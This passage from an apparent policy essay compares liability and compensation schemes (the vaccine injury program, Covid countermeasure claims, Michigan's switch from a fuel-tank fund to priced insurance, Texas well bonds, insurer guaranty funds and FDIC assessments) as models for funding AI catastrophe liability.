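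### The liability that remains

The 1986 act protects a manufacturer from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. The Bruesewitz family argued that a side effect was avoidable if the company could have used a safer design. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that a different design could avoid any side effect, so under the family's reading no side effect would be "unavoidable" and no manufacturer would be protected. He also noted that the act mentions bad manufacture and bad warnings, two of the three usual grounds for suing over a product, but not the third, bad design.

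Sotomayor thought a side effect should count as unavoidable only if no feasible design would have prevented it without making the vaccine much more expensive or less effective. Scalia objected that judges couldn't apply that test because nobody had said how much extra cost or lost effectiveness was too much.

The ruling left manufacturers liable for contaminated or badly made batches. They can also owe punitive damages if they commit fraud or wrongfully withhold information. A company that sells a bad batch can lose its license and its customers as well. The Heritage Foundation (2025) therefore goes too far in saying that the act removed manufacturers' economic motive to make safe products.

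Still, some design claims had succeeded in court. The National Research Council found only eight reported cases before 1985 in which courts had held anyone liable for a defective vaccine. Four involved faulty batches, such as a supposedly killed polio vaccine that contained live virus, and families could still sue over those today. The other four were design claims over a combination vaccine in which a new preservative had activated the pertussis component, and *Bruesewitz* would probably bar them now.

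### Regulators in place of lawsuits

In the majority opinion, Scalia argued that other parts of the law serve the purpose of lawsuits over a vaccine's design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must license each vaccine, and the license specifies how the company must make it. More than 90 regulations cover the manufacturing process, including a factory's plumbing. Manufacturers and doctors must report adverse reactions, and the FDA can revoke the license of an unsafe vaccine. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *New White Paper Analyzes U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System and Suggests Improvements* describes several monitoring systems, some of which collect reports of possible injuries while others actively search for problems.

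The best example for this argument is RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine approved in 1998. Within a year, health officials suspended its use after reports of a rare bowel obstruction in infants. The manufacturer soon withdrew the vaccine, a result that a lawsuit would have taken years to reach.

Sotomayor objected that removing unsafe vaccines is easier than getting companies to improve acceptable ones. The FDA reviews the designs that companies submit and does not require the safest feasible one. Most routine childhood vaccines had only one or two manufacturers, so a company had little reason to improve a vaccine that was already profitable.

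The history of DTP fits her concern only partly. Japan switched to a version with fewer side effects in 1981, but American infants did not get one for their first doses until 1996. The act protected manufacturers for most of that time, but they had not switched in the first seven years either, when they were fully exposed to lawsuits. American health officials eventually recommended the newer vaccine, and the old one disappeared from the market. Since manufacturers depend heavily on official recommendations for their sales, health officials can push them to improve a design even without lawsuits.

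### Did vaccines become less safe?

*Is “Delitigation” Associated with a Change in Product Safety?* (DeLong, 2017) is the study that most directly supports the critics. It compared vaccines licensed before and after the act and found significantly more reported adverse events for the later ones. DeLong then used a statistical method to separate the part of this difference explained by the two groups' measured characteristics from the part that was not, and attributed the difference to the change in the law.

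That conclusion is hard to accept. An unexplained difference can come from anything the researcher did not measure, and the two groups contain different vaccines, for different diseases, given to people of different ages. Doctors and parents are also more likely to report a suspected reaction to a new vaccine than to a familiar one, and a report does not prove that the vaccine caused the problem. The national reporting system began only in 1990, so it has no reports from when manufacturers still faced lawsuits.

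The awards in the table above do not show the same pattern. Among vaccines introduced after the act, those for chickenpox and rotavirus have low award rates, but the adult pertussis combination has a fairly high one. Awards are also a poor measure of safety, because they depend on who gets the vaccine and which injuries the government has put on its list.

Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, found that the program lowered vaccine prices without affecting safety, the opposite of DeLong's conclusion. They argued that if a regulator already requires more safety than lawsuits would produce, removing the lawsuits only removes a cost. However, serious injuries are so rare that a modest decline in safety could easily go undetected.

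The evidence that the act made vaccines more attractive to produce is somewhat better. DeLong (2018), in *Can 'delitigation' transform an industry?*, found that a manufacturer's share price rose more when a new vaccine was licensed after the act than before it. Drug companies that did not make vaccines saw no such change when their new drugs were licensed, so a general stock market trend is a less likely explanation. Investors valued the protection, but the share prices do not show whether they expected manufacturers to sell more vaccines or to spend less on safety.

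### Covid-19 vaccines

People who blame a Covid-19 vaccine for an injury must use a different program, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Congress designed it for emergencies, when the government wants companies to produce vaccines and drugs quickly. It pays claims with public money, so manufacturers contribute nothing. They are also immune from almost all lawsuits unless they engaged in willful misconduct.

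Claimants get much less from the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. They generally have one year from vaccination to file, and HRSA, rather than a court, decides the claim. The program does not pay for pain and suffering or for lawyers. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims of all kinds and found 149 eligible, or 1.9%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Only 90 people had received money, and another 6,756 claims were awaiting a decision.

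The 1.9% rate is not directly comparable with the main program's 85%. Some claimants never sent the required medical records, which is probably more common when they have no paid lawyer, and Covid-19 claims may be weaker on average. But a difference this large suggests that the rules matter a great deal, and that a fund can promise compensation to everyone while paying very few claimants.

Congress could move Covid-19 vaccines into the main program by passing a law that also taxed them. This would give claimants a better chance, but pending Covid-19 claims could roughly triple the main program's backlog unless Congress also allowed more special masters.

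### Changes under the current health department

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, has made vaccine injuries a priority. On October 8, 2026, his department announced four initiatives to improve how it reports, tracks, studies and treats them (Gleeson, 2026, *HHS launches 4 new vaccine injury research, reporting initiatives*). Reuters described the announcement as his latest step to reshape federal vaccine policy (Aboulenein, *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*).

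Changing the injury table would affect the fund much more. The Secretary can add or remove injuries by regulation. The department added shoulder injuries in 2017 and issued a rule removing them in January 2021, but later rescinded that rule. The Congressional Research Service noted in May 2026 that news reports had speculated that Kennedy might add autism or encephalopathy, a general term for brain disease. Opponents could challenge such a change in court.

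Extensive research has found no link between vaccines and autism. If a regulation still added autism to the program's injury table, claimants whose symptoms appeared within the listed time would no longer have to prove that a vaccine caused them. The average award over the program's lifetime is about $378,000, so fewer than 11,000 awards would use up $4 billion. More than 100,000 of the children born in the United States each year are later diagnosed with autism. A single regulation could therefore exhaust a fund that has collected more than it needs for decades.

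### Why a disaster fund is harder to run

The program's costs are easy to predict as long as the table stays roughly the same. It has paid between $174 million and $282 million every year since 2011, so a fixed tax can cover the payments. Even the most expensive year came to less than 2% of the amount available from the American nuclear pool for a single accident. A disaster fund, by contrast, may pay nothing for decades and then need billions of dollars at once.

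Vaccine claimants are also unusually easy to identify. Most have a medical record showing what they received and when, and the government can use thousands of earlier cases to decide which injuries to presume a vaccine caused. People harmed by a new kind of disaster would have no such presumptions to rely on, and they might struggle to prove that it had harmed them.

The strongest reason for protecting vaccine manufacturers from lawsuits was that vaccines also benefit people who never receive them. Congress wanted companies to make more vaccines, and it already had a regulator that could test them and take them off the market. Proposals for AI funds that cite the vaccine program need both a similar reason to weaken liability and a regulator that can enforce safety in place of lawsuits.

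## Leaking fuel tanks: a measured comparison of flat fees and priced insurance

Underground fuel tanks at American gas stations often leak. In many states, owners pay a flat fee to a state fund, which pays for cleanup. Michigan closed its fund in 1995 and made owners buy private insurance priced according to each tank's risk, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Economists could therefore compare leaks under the two systems, which the nuclear, oil and vaccine funds don't allow. Leaks fell considerably more in Michigan, probably because old tanks became expensive to insure.

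### How the state funds worked

Before 1990 nearly all of these tanks were single-walled and made of bare steel, which rusts. Even a small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up, and a large one could ruin a town's wells. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave owners ten years to protect old tanks against corrosion.

The EPA also required owners to show that they could pay for a leak. Many stations are small businesses, and a bad leak can easily cost more than all their future profits are worth (Yin, Kunreuther and White, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, 2011). Owners could buy at least $1 million of insurance or join a state fund. The rules also allow bonds and other guarantees, but owners mainly use the first two options (EPA, 2014).

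Private insurance was scarce and expensive in the 1980s, and station owners warned that the requirement would put many of them out of business. Many state legislatures responded by creating funds. An owner typically paid $100 per tank per year, whether the tank was new fiberglass or thirty-year-old steel. A fuel tax of about 1 cent a gallon provided most of the money. Members were supposed to meet the federal technical standards, but states seldom refused to pay those who did not. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that getting leaks cleaned up mattered more than punishing owners who had broken the rules.

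Unlike the international oil spill fund, the tank funds paid bills that owners would otherwise have owed, at least up to the value of their businesses. An owner whose tank leaked still lost business during the cleanup and had to buy a new tank, but the fund paid for most of the rest.

By the mid-1990s, claims had also made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent, while Indiana had set its fuel tax high enough to avoid this. Illinois raised its tax by 0.8 cents a gallon. Michigan's fund needed another $234 million, but the public opposed a higher fuel tax, so the legislature closed the fund to new claims. Michigan's tank owners needed private insurance from July 1, 1995.

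### What insurers charged for an old tank

One large insurer, Zurich, charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and as much as $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak raised its premium by 10% to 20%. In 1997 three insurers quoted $825 to $1,350 a year for a station with three new fiberglass tanks. For a station with three unprotected steel tanks from 1975, one insurer quoted $3,800, another $5,610, and the third refused to insure it.

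These differences were large enough to affect an owner's decisions. Replacing three 25-year-old single-walled tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums, according to Yin and colleagues, while the owner would gain about $2,700 by waiting, so early replacement would be worthwhile. Under a state fund, it would save the owner nothing in fees. A double-walled replacement tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years.

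### Leaks before and after the switch

Yin and colleagues examined state records of about 236,000 tanks and every reported leak from 1990 to 2003. They counted leaks by facility because the equipment often cannot show which of several tanks is leaking. Most facilities were gas stations, but others included airports and factories. They left out 1995 because Michigan switched midway through that year.

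| State | System after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere as owners replaced old tanks to meet the federal rules. To estimate the effect of insurance, the economists subtracted the fall in Illinois from the fall in Michigan:

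3.95 − 2.42 = 1.53 fewer leaks per 100 facilities per year

That is 23% of Michigan's original leak rate, which is consistent with the paper's headline figure of "more than 20 percent." It amounts to about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000 per leak, Michigan avoided about $400 million of damage.

This calculation assumes that without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.51, compared with the actual 2.56. On that assumption, insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks. Using Indiana's percentage lowers the estimate to about 1,600. The benefit is still large under either assumption, with a leak rate 23% to 27% lower than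 it would have been without the switch.

### Other explanations

Stations closed at nearly the same rate in all three states, so insurance probably did not reduce leaks simply by driving small stations out of business. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of facilities still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. An extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year for insurance was probably too little to close a profitable station.

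The stations that closed in Michigan had leaked nearly twice as often while open as those that closed in Illinois. This difference in which stations closed accounts for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois.

The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell by 57% in Michigan, 41% in Illinois and 36% in Indiana. The number of tanks over 20 years old at each such station stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois and 15% in Indiana. This fits the idea that Michigan's owners replaced or removed old tanks sooner, but installation dates are missing for 14% of Michigan's tanks, 53% of Illinois's and 64% of Indiana's.

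Some of the benefit came from stations doing early what federal law would soon require. The number of operating stations in Illinois dropped abruptly in 1999, just after the deadline for protecting old tanks. Michigan had no such drop because most of its substandard stations had already closed or upgraded.

Reported leaks could also fall because owners hid more of them. An owner with private insurance has more reason to hide a leak, since reporting it raises the premium. But the federal penalty for failing to report was $11,000 a day, and an insurer could cancel the cover of an owner who had concealed a leak. A hidden leak could also be discovered, because inspectors visited 30% to 40% of facilities a year in Michigan and Illinois, and buyers of a station normally test the soil. Yin and colleagues could not rule out that owners in Michigan hid more leaks, but thought it unlikely.

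The opposite problem could have occurred before the switch. Owners who knew the state fund was about to close had a reason to report old leaks while the state would still pay, which would have inflated Michigan's earlier figures. But a last-minute rush cannot explain the whole difference between the states, because Michigan's leak rate was already higher than Illinois's in 1990 and stayed higher every year through 1995.

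The study's main weakness is that it covers only one state that switched. Its margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for any other changes in Michigan after 1995. Nine other states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues called for similar studies there. A companion paper by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, used less detailed statewide data and found that leaks fell in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance.

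Besides changing how prices varied, the switch ended a subsidy for owners. Insurers also turned away some of the worst tanks, and some offered discounts to owners who hired particular companies to test for leaks. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these changes, not the effect of risk-rated prices alone. It also does not show whether the state funds made owners more careless than they would have been with no fund, because all three states already had one when the data began.

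### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a similar change in an industry with many judgment-proof firms. Texas requires oil and gas companies to plug their wells with cement when production ends, to protect groundwater. If a company goes bankrupt first, the state has to plug its "orphan" wells. Four-fifths of producers had revenue of about $1 million a year or less. According to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed in 2001 and 2002, usually because the company had shut down and had no assets.

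A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond, and nearly all of them bought one from an insurer. If a producer shuts down and leaves pollution or unplugged wells behind, the insurer pays the state up to the value of the bond. The insurer can try to recover that money from the producer, so it wants customers who are careful and solvent. The value of the bond depended only on the number and depth of the wells, but its price depended on risk. A safe company with five wells might pay $330 a year, while a risky one might pay $2,475 and also have to put up collateral.

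Companies had to comply when they next renewed their annual licenses, between March 2002 and February 2003. Renewal dates depended on when each company had first registered, so they were unrelated to its safety or finances. This let Boomhower compare output at companies that already had bonds with output at companies that did not yet need them, in the same month and at the same oil price.

The requirement raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal level of about 10%. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* shows that small companies accounted for most of the increase. In the first year of the requirement, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left, up from 17% the year before, while the share of the largest fifth that left was 7% in both years. The smallest 80% of producers also cut their output by about 5% once they had bonds.

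Environmental results improved too. The number of orphan wells left by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules per drilling lease fell by about a quarter. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, notes that violations fell only among small drillers, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the industry. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production.

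The environmental figures compare Texas before and after the law, so they are weaker evidence than the figures on departures and output. When Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such change, as a comparison, the estimated fall in the share of departing companies that left orphan wells was similar. The estimate for blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, is harder to believe. Blowouts per drilling rig fell by 69%, or 51% after allowing for the trend in Louisiana. But small producers had caused only about 40% of blowouts, so the rate could not have fallen that far unless larger companies also improved. The bonds seem to have had little effect on larger companies, so something else probably contributed.

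The bonds have been much less successful at paying for cleanup. A company with ten wells could cover all of them with a single $25,000 bond. In fiscal 2015, bond money from bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of what Texas spent plugging wells, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas. Cowan (2026) reported in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* that the bill for dealing with the state's orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026.

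Bonds have not ended the judgment-proof problem either. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of American wells that changed owners between 1992 and 2023. Wells near the end of their lives tended to go to companies worth little, and wells that changed hands were less likely to end up plugged.

### Why premiums can work where fines fail

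A fine does little to deter a company that can escape it through bankruptcy. Boomhower describes earlier research by Alberini and Austin, who found fewer toxic releases in states with strict liability, except among the smallest firms. An insurance premium avoids this problem because a company pays it before any accident, while it still has money.

Premiums can reduce harm by making companies more careful or by driving the riskiest ones out of the market. In Michigan, owners who stayed in business appear to have become more careful, while in Texas many of the riskiest companies left. Boomhower points out that if insurers cannot observe care at all, compulsory insurance works only by driving companies out.

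Insurers can unusually easily observe how much care the owner of a fuel tank takes. Most leaks come from rust, so an insurer can learn much of what it needs from the tank's age, material and number of walls. Leaks are also common enough for insurers to learn which tanks are dangerous. The EPA estimated around 2010 that the United States had 6,300 new leaks a year. A leak at one station does not cause leaks at others, so an insurer with thousands of customers can predict its yearly losses fairly well.

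Even so, insurers did not always find tanks easy to price. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* classed them with earthquakes, as risks where both the odds and the size of a loss are uncertain. In the 1980s insurers often refused to cover tanks that did not meet the EPA's new standards. By 1995 enough companies sold cover that Michigan could rely on them. State funds had filled the gap in the meantime, and a flat levy may be a reasonable way to start when nobody can yet estimate the risk. But insurers could learn from thousands of leaks that each cost about as much as a house. AI risk is harder to price because the first serious accident might be a catastrophe, and insurers would have no such record to learn from.

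## Failed banks and insurers: funds in which the survivors pay

When an American insurer fails, state guaranty associations bill its surviving competitors for much of what it owed its customers. Banks instead pay the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in advance, at rates that depend on how risky each bank appears, and they can owe a special charge after an unusually dangerous failure. One proposal for making AI developers pay for a rival's catastrophe borrows from both systems.

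Funds for failed banks and insurers cover bankruptcies rather than accidents and protect a company's customers rather than bystanders. Banks and insurers fail often enough for economists to measure how the funds affect risk-taking. Flat charges seem to have encouraged risk-taking, and there is little direct evidence that the surviving companies monitored one another. The FDIC's risk-rated charges give banks a better incentive to limit risk, but the formula did not account for the main weaknesses of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023.

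### How insurers pay for a failed competitor

Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, describe how the system works for home insurance. When a court orders an insurer into liquidation, the guaranty association in each state where it did business takes over its claims there, typically up to about $300,000 per claimant. Selling the failed company's assets can take more than a decade and usually raises too little. The association bills the solvent insurers for the rest:

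insurer's assessment = shortfall × (insurer's premiums in the state ÷ all members' premiums in the state)

The formula bases each insurer's share on its premiums from the year or two before the failure. It does not adjust for risk, so a cautious insurer owes as much as a reckless one of the same size. Only New York collects the money before an insurer fails.

States also limit what an insurer must pay each year, usually to 1% or 2% of its premiums. Alabama's limit is 1% for most kinds of property and casualty insurance, according to NCIGF's *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* (2025). Suppose a failure leaves a shortfall of $300 million in a state with a 1% limit, where insurers collect $10 billion in premiums a year. An insurer that collects $200 million of those premiums would owe $6 million and pay it over three years.

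The insurer may get most of this back. Alabama lets insurers subtract 20% of an assessment from their state taxes each year for five years. At an interest rate of 5%, those credits are worth about 87 cents for each dollar paid, so the $6 million assessment would cost the insurer about $800,000 after the credits. State taxpayers would bear the rest. Some states use surcharges instead. California, for example, has insurers recover health insurance assessments from their policyholders, according to NOLHGA's *Tax Offsets*.

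The law charged surviving insurers for the 1990 assessments that covered failed life and health insurers, but much of the cost was passed on to taxpayers. *Why the life insurance industry did not face an "S&L-type" crisis* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1993) reports an estimate that state taxpayers ultimately paid 73.6%, federal taxpayers 8.9%, and the surviving insurers' shareholders 17.5%.

### How banks pay

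The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. Every bank pays a quarterly assessment based on its size and risk. In 2023 the yearly rate for large banks ranged from 2.5 to 42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of their assets minus their equity. A bank whose assets exceeded its equity by $100 billion would have paid between $25 million and $420 million a year.

Customers with more than $250,000 in a failed bank can normally lose some of the excess. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government feared that customers would rush to withdraw money from other banks, so it protected all deposits at the two banks. The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of such a rescue through a special assessment on the industry.

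The rules are in the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025). The FDIC charged each banking organization according to its uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, and exempted the first $5 billion. As a result, only 114 organizations had to pay, and most of the country's roughly 4,400 insured institutions owed nothing. The rate was 3.36 basis points a quarter for seven quarters and 2.97 in the eighth, for a total of 26.49. A bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits would have paid about $53 million:

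($25 billion − $5 billion) × 0.2649% ≈ $53 million

| Charge | When firms pay | What determines a firm's share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State guaranty assessment | After a failure | Premiums in the state | $6m before tax credits, for an insurer with 2% of the market |
| Regular FDIC assessment | Every quarter | Size and estimated risk | $25m to $420m a year, for a bank with $100bn of assets minus equity |
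| 2023 special assessment | Over two years, after the failures | Uninsured deposits above $5bn | $53m in total, for a bank with $25bn of uninsured deposits |

The FDIC did not know at first how much the banks would owe in total. Its estimate rose from $16.3 billion in November 2023, according to Davis Polk's *FDIC finalizes $16.3 billion special assessment* (2023), to $19.2 billion the following March, and was down to $16.7 billion by September 2025. Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company was also suing for $1.71 billion that it said it had on deposit at the bank. In January 2026 the American Bankers Association asked the FDIC to stop collecting until the courts had settled the dispute, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges FDIC to pause special assessment collection* (2026). The FDIC had already promised to credit any overpayment against banks' future assessments.

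The FDIC based the charge on deposits from before the failures, so no bank could reduce its bill by changing its business afterward. For the same reason, the charge could encourage caution only by showing banks what they might owe next time.

### How guaranty funds affected insurers' risk-taking

An insurer's owners lose their investment if it fails, with or without a guaranty association. Their capital works like a retained loss equal to everything the firm has, so on this account a guaranty should not change how careful the insurer is. But without a guaranty, an insurer that looks unsafe may also lose customers or have to lower its prices. A guaranty gives customers less reason to check whether their insurer is safe, so the insurer loses less revenue by taking risks.

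The states adopted their guaranty laws for property and liability insurers at different times, mostly between 1969 and 1982. *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, by Mayers, Lee and Smith, compares insurers' investments before and after the laws. The investments became riskier after the laws, but the increase in risk was statistically significant only for insurers owned by shareholders. Because the adoption dates varied, a single national event, such as a change in interest rates, is less likely to explain the result.

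The difference between types of owners makes sense, because shareholders keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, while the guaranty association covers much of the loss if it fails. The owners of a mutual insurer have less to gain, because they would be gambling with money set aside for their own claims. However, a statistically significant increase in only one group does not prove that the two groups responded differently, since an increase among mutual insurers may have been harder to detect.

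Insurers can also take risks by selling too many policies too cheaply. Premiums come in immediately, while claims may arrive years later, so a struggling insurer can use new customers' money to stay open. Bohn and Hall (1997), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, found that more than a third of failed property and casualty insurers had increased their total premiums by over 50% in the two years before they failed. Growth was fastest in the kinds of insurance where claims take longest to arrive, which fits the idea that insurers were using premiums as a loan. Some of these companies may have grown too fast by mistake, and might have done so even without a guaranty.

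States could reduce the problem by charging riskier insurers more. David Cummins worked out formulas for this in *Risk-Based Premiums for Insurance Guaranty Funds* in 1988, but the associations still charge by premium volume.

### State deposit insurance before the FDIC

The best evidence on flat charges comes from earlier bank funds. Eight states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. Member banks paid a small percentage of their deposits each year and could owe a limited extra charge if the fund ran low. State-chartered banks could join, but the Supreme Court ruled that national banks, which had federal charters, could not. Insured and uninsured banks therefore competed in the same towns.

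Calomiris and Jaremski (2019), in *Stealing Deposits*, used this division to measure what insurance did. The working-paper version, Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), covers 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks from 1900 to 1920. In simplified form, their calculation was

effect of insurance = (change at insured state banks − change at national banks in the same state) − (change at state banks − change at national banks in neighboring states without insurance)

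The first part removes anything that affected all banks in a state, such as a good harvest. The second removes any general tendency for state banks to grow faster than national ones.

By this measure, insurance raised a bank's deposits by 30.8% and its loans by 24.9%. Cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets. Capital fell by 2.6 points, so for every $100 of assets, an insured bank had $2.60 less of its owners' money to absorb losses.

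Depositors at insured banks had stopped considering risk. Uninsured state banks lost deposits when they had little capital or made too many loans, but insured banks lost almost none for these reasons. The timing also suggests that insurance was the cause. Nebraska passed its law in 1909, but deposits at its state banks did not jump until the law took effect in 1911.

Insurance had much larger effects where banks had a tempting risk to take. Crop prices nearly doubled during World War I, and insured banks in counties that grew the crops whose prices rose lent heavily to farmers who wanted to expand. Before the war, insurance had lowered banks' cash by only 0.4 points, although it had lowered capital by 2.2. A fund can therefore look harmless for years until its members find a profitable risk to take.

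Prices collapsed after 1920, and so did all of the insurance systems. Depositors lost money in every system except Texas's. The stronger banks could leave by taking a national charter, and after the collapse began they did so at nearly eight times the rate in neighboring states. Each departure left fewer banks to pay for the failures.

Bank risk increased more in Nebraska and South Dakota, where state banks had to join, than in Kansas, where they could choose. Calomiris and Jaremski's explanation is that safe banks in Kansas subsidized risky ones less because they could stay out.

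Felipe Aldunate, however, used a similar method in 2015 and found that insured banks gained deposits but did not take more risk or fail more often. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference to Aldunate's smaller sample, which covered three pairs of states just before and just after insurance began. Their result is more convincing because their data cover more banks and many more years.

The result applies less directly to a fund for accidents. Depositors can choose a safer bank, so insuring them removes a source of pressure on banks to be careful. People who live near a reactor or an oil route usually have no say in which company operates there, so compensating them removes much less of that pressure.

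### Whether the survivors monitored one another

Insurers that would have to pay for a competitor's failure usually cannot inspect its books, but they can press state regulators to be stricter. Tax credits weaken their incentive to do so, because an insurer that recovers most of its assessment through the credits has little reason to care how large the assessment is.

*The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1996) compares life insurers in states where taxpayers bore the cost of failures with those in states where they did not. Where taxpayers did not pay, insurers' portfolios had less overall risk, as measured by the stock market. These insurers held more risky assets, but they also had more capital to absorb losses.

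This fits the idea that insurers watch one another when their own money is at stake, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison measures how much risk insurers took, not whether anyone monitored them. Only about a dozen states had no tax credits in the early 1990s, and they may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter regulators. Bohn and Hall found that failed insurers had done less to exploit the guaranty system where regulators had more resources, which suggests that supervisors mattered too.

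The failure of Executive Life of California shows how much monitoring could miss. Its assets grew from $29 million in 1975 to $13.1 billion in 1989, and by the end of 1990, 62.7% of them were in junk bonds, the debt of companies with poor credit. An 8.3% fall in the value of those bonds would have wiped out its capital and reserves, according to *Junk Bond Holdings, Premium Tax Offsets, and Risk Exposure* (Brewer and Mondschean, 1993). Yet it had AM Best's second-highest rating at the end of 1988, and regulators did not seize it until April 1991. Competitors could see its rapid growth, but they did not stop it in time either.

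There is better evidence that surviving insurers try to avoid paying. Abramson and colleagues studied 48 failures of home insurers between 2000 and 2016. They compared each solvent insurer's business in states where the failing company operated with its business in other states. While the failing company was in trouble, solvent insurers' premiums fell by 6.5% in the affected states. After it was declared insolvent, their premiums there were 10.5% lower than before the trouble began. Some insurers left those states altogether.

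An insurer that shrinks before another insurer fails reduces its share of the coming assessment. If it shrinks afterward, it lowers its yearly payment limit, so it can spread the same bill over more years. It may also want to avoid concentrating its risks in places where it will already be paying the failed company's claims.

The savings can look small compared with the lost business. The insurer in the earlier example would give up $13 million in premiums to save at most $390,000 of its $6 million bill. Premiums also fell after failures unrelated to weather, such as one caused by an accounting error in Florida, so hurricanes, which can ruin one insurer and scare off others, do not explain every decline. The effect was more than twice as large in states without tax credits, and it was insignificant in New York, where a failure does not trigger a bill. These comparisons are good evidence that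 the assessments were partly responsible.

Tax credits therefore make insurers less likely to abandon a state after a failure, but also give them less reason to prevent one. Regulators rely on customers as well as competitors to watch for trouble. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that they discourage insurers from advertising the guaranty, partly so that customers will keep checking whether an insurer is sound.

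Banks have monitored one another successfully when they had more at stake and more power over each other. Before the Civil War, banks in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa formed small groups whose members guaranteed one another's debts and could discipline or close a reckless member. Calomiris found that these systems were stable and survived financial panics. Modern banks have less at stake and less authority. If a bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits had put the yearly chance of failures like those of 2023 at 1%, its expected charge would have been only $530,000 a year, and it could not have ordered Silicon Valley Bank to change anything.

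### How the FDIC scores risk

Flat premiums were also part of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The associations used short-term deposits to make long-term mortgage loans at fixed rates, so when interest rates soared, they had to pay depositors more than they earned on old loans. Their capital fell from 5.6% of assets in 1978 to 0.6% in 1982, which left an association with $1 billion of assets only about $6 million of its owners' money to lose. Federal insurance let these associations keep attracting deposits, and many put the money into risky investments. By 1993 the government had spent $84.4 billion closing 653 of them, and expected the total to exceed $200 billion.

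Congress authorized risk-based premiums in 1991, and the FDIC introduced them in 1993, sorting banks into nine groups by capital and supervisors' ratings. But a 1996 law stopped the FDIC from charging the safest group while the fund was full, and more than 90% of banks paid nothing for most of the next decade. A bank in that group could take somewhat more risk without paying more.

Congress removed this restriction in 2006, shortly before the financial crisis. The FDIC adjusted its formula in 2009 and introduced a new scorecard for large banks in April 2011, after more than 300 banks had failed since the start of 2008. By then the fund had run out of money, and the FDIC had made banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

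On the scorecard that the FDIC used for most large banks in 2023, the supervisors' confidential rating counted for 30% of a bank's performance score. Measures such as capital and earnings, which indicate whether a bank could survive losses on its loans and other assets, counted for 50%. Measures of whether it could survive withdrawals counted for the other 20%. The FDIC then raised or lowered the score by up to a fifth, depending on how much it would probably lose if the bank failed. Apart from a few adjustments, the final score determined the bank's premium.

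Silicon Valley Bank had two weaknesses that these measures mostly missed. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Yet the scorecard counted uninsured checking deposits as stable funding. The bank also had about $15 billion of losses, nearly as much as its equity, on bonds it planned to hold until they matured. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, so they did not lower its capital score.

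Both facts were in the bank's public accounts, but the FDIC's formula made poor use of them. The supervisors' rating was supposed to catch what the ratios missed, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not made the bank fix problems quickly enough after identifying them.

The FDIC adopted the special assessment, which charged banks for uninsured deposits, eight months after the failures. After the worst failures of 2008, it had taken more than two years to introduce the scorecard. Billing banks for a known loss is much quicker than working out which measures will predict the next one.

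A formula like this works best when the same warning signs keep predicting the same failures. An old steel fuel tank is likely to rust whatever its owner is charged, so its age remains a useful guide. But a bank can change its investments within months, and if the formula raises the price of one risk, the bank can switch to another that the formula leaves out. The FDIC built its scorecard after a crisis in which banks had made too many bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank had mostly bought government-backed bonds, which were very likely to be repaid but lost value when interest rates rose, as the savings and loan associations' mortgages had forty years earlier.

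## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe today

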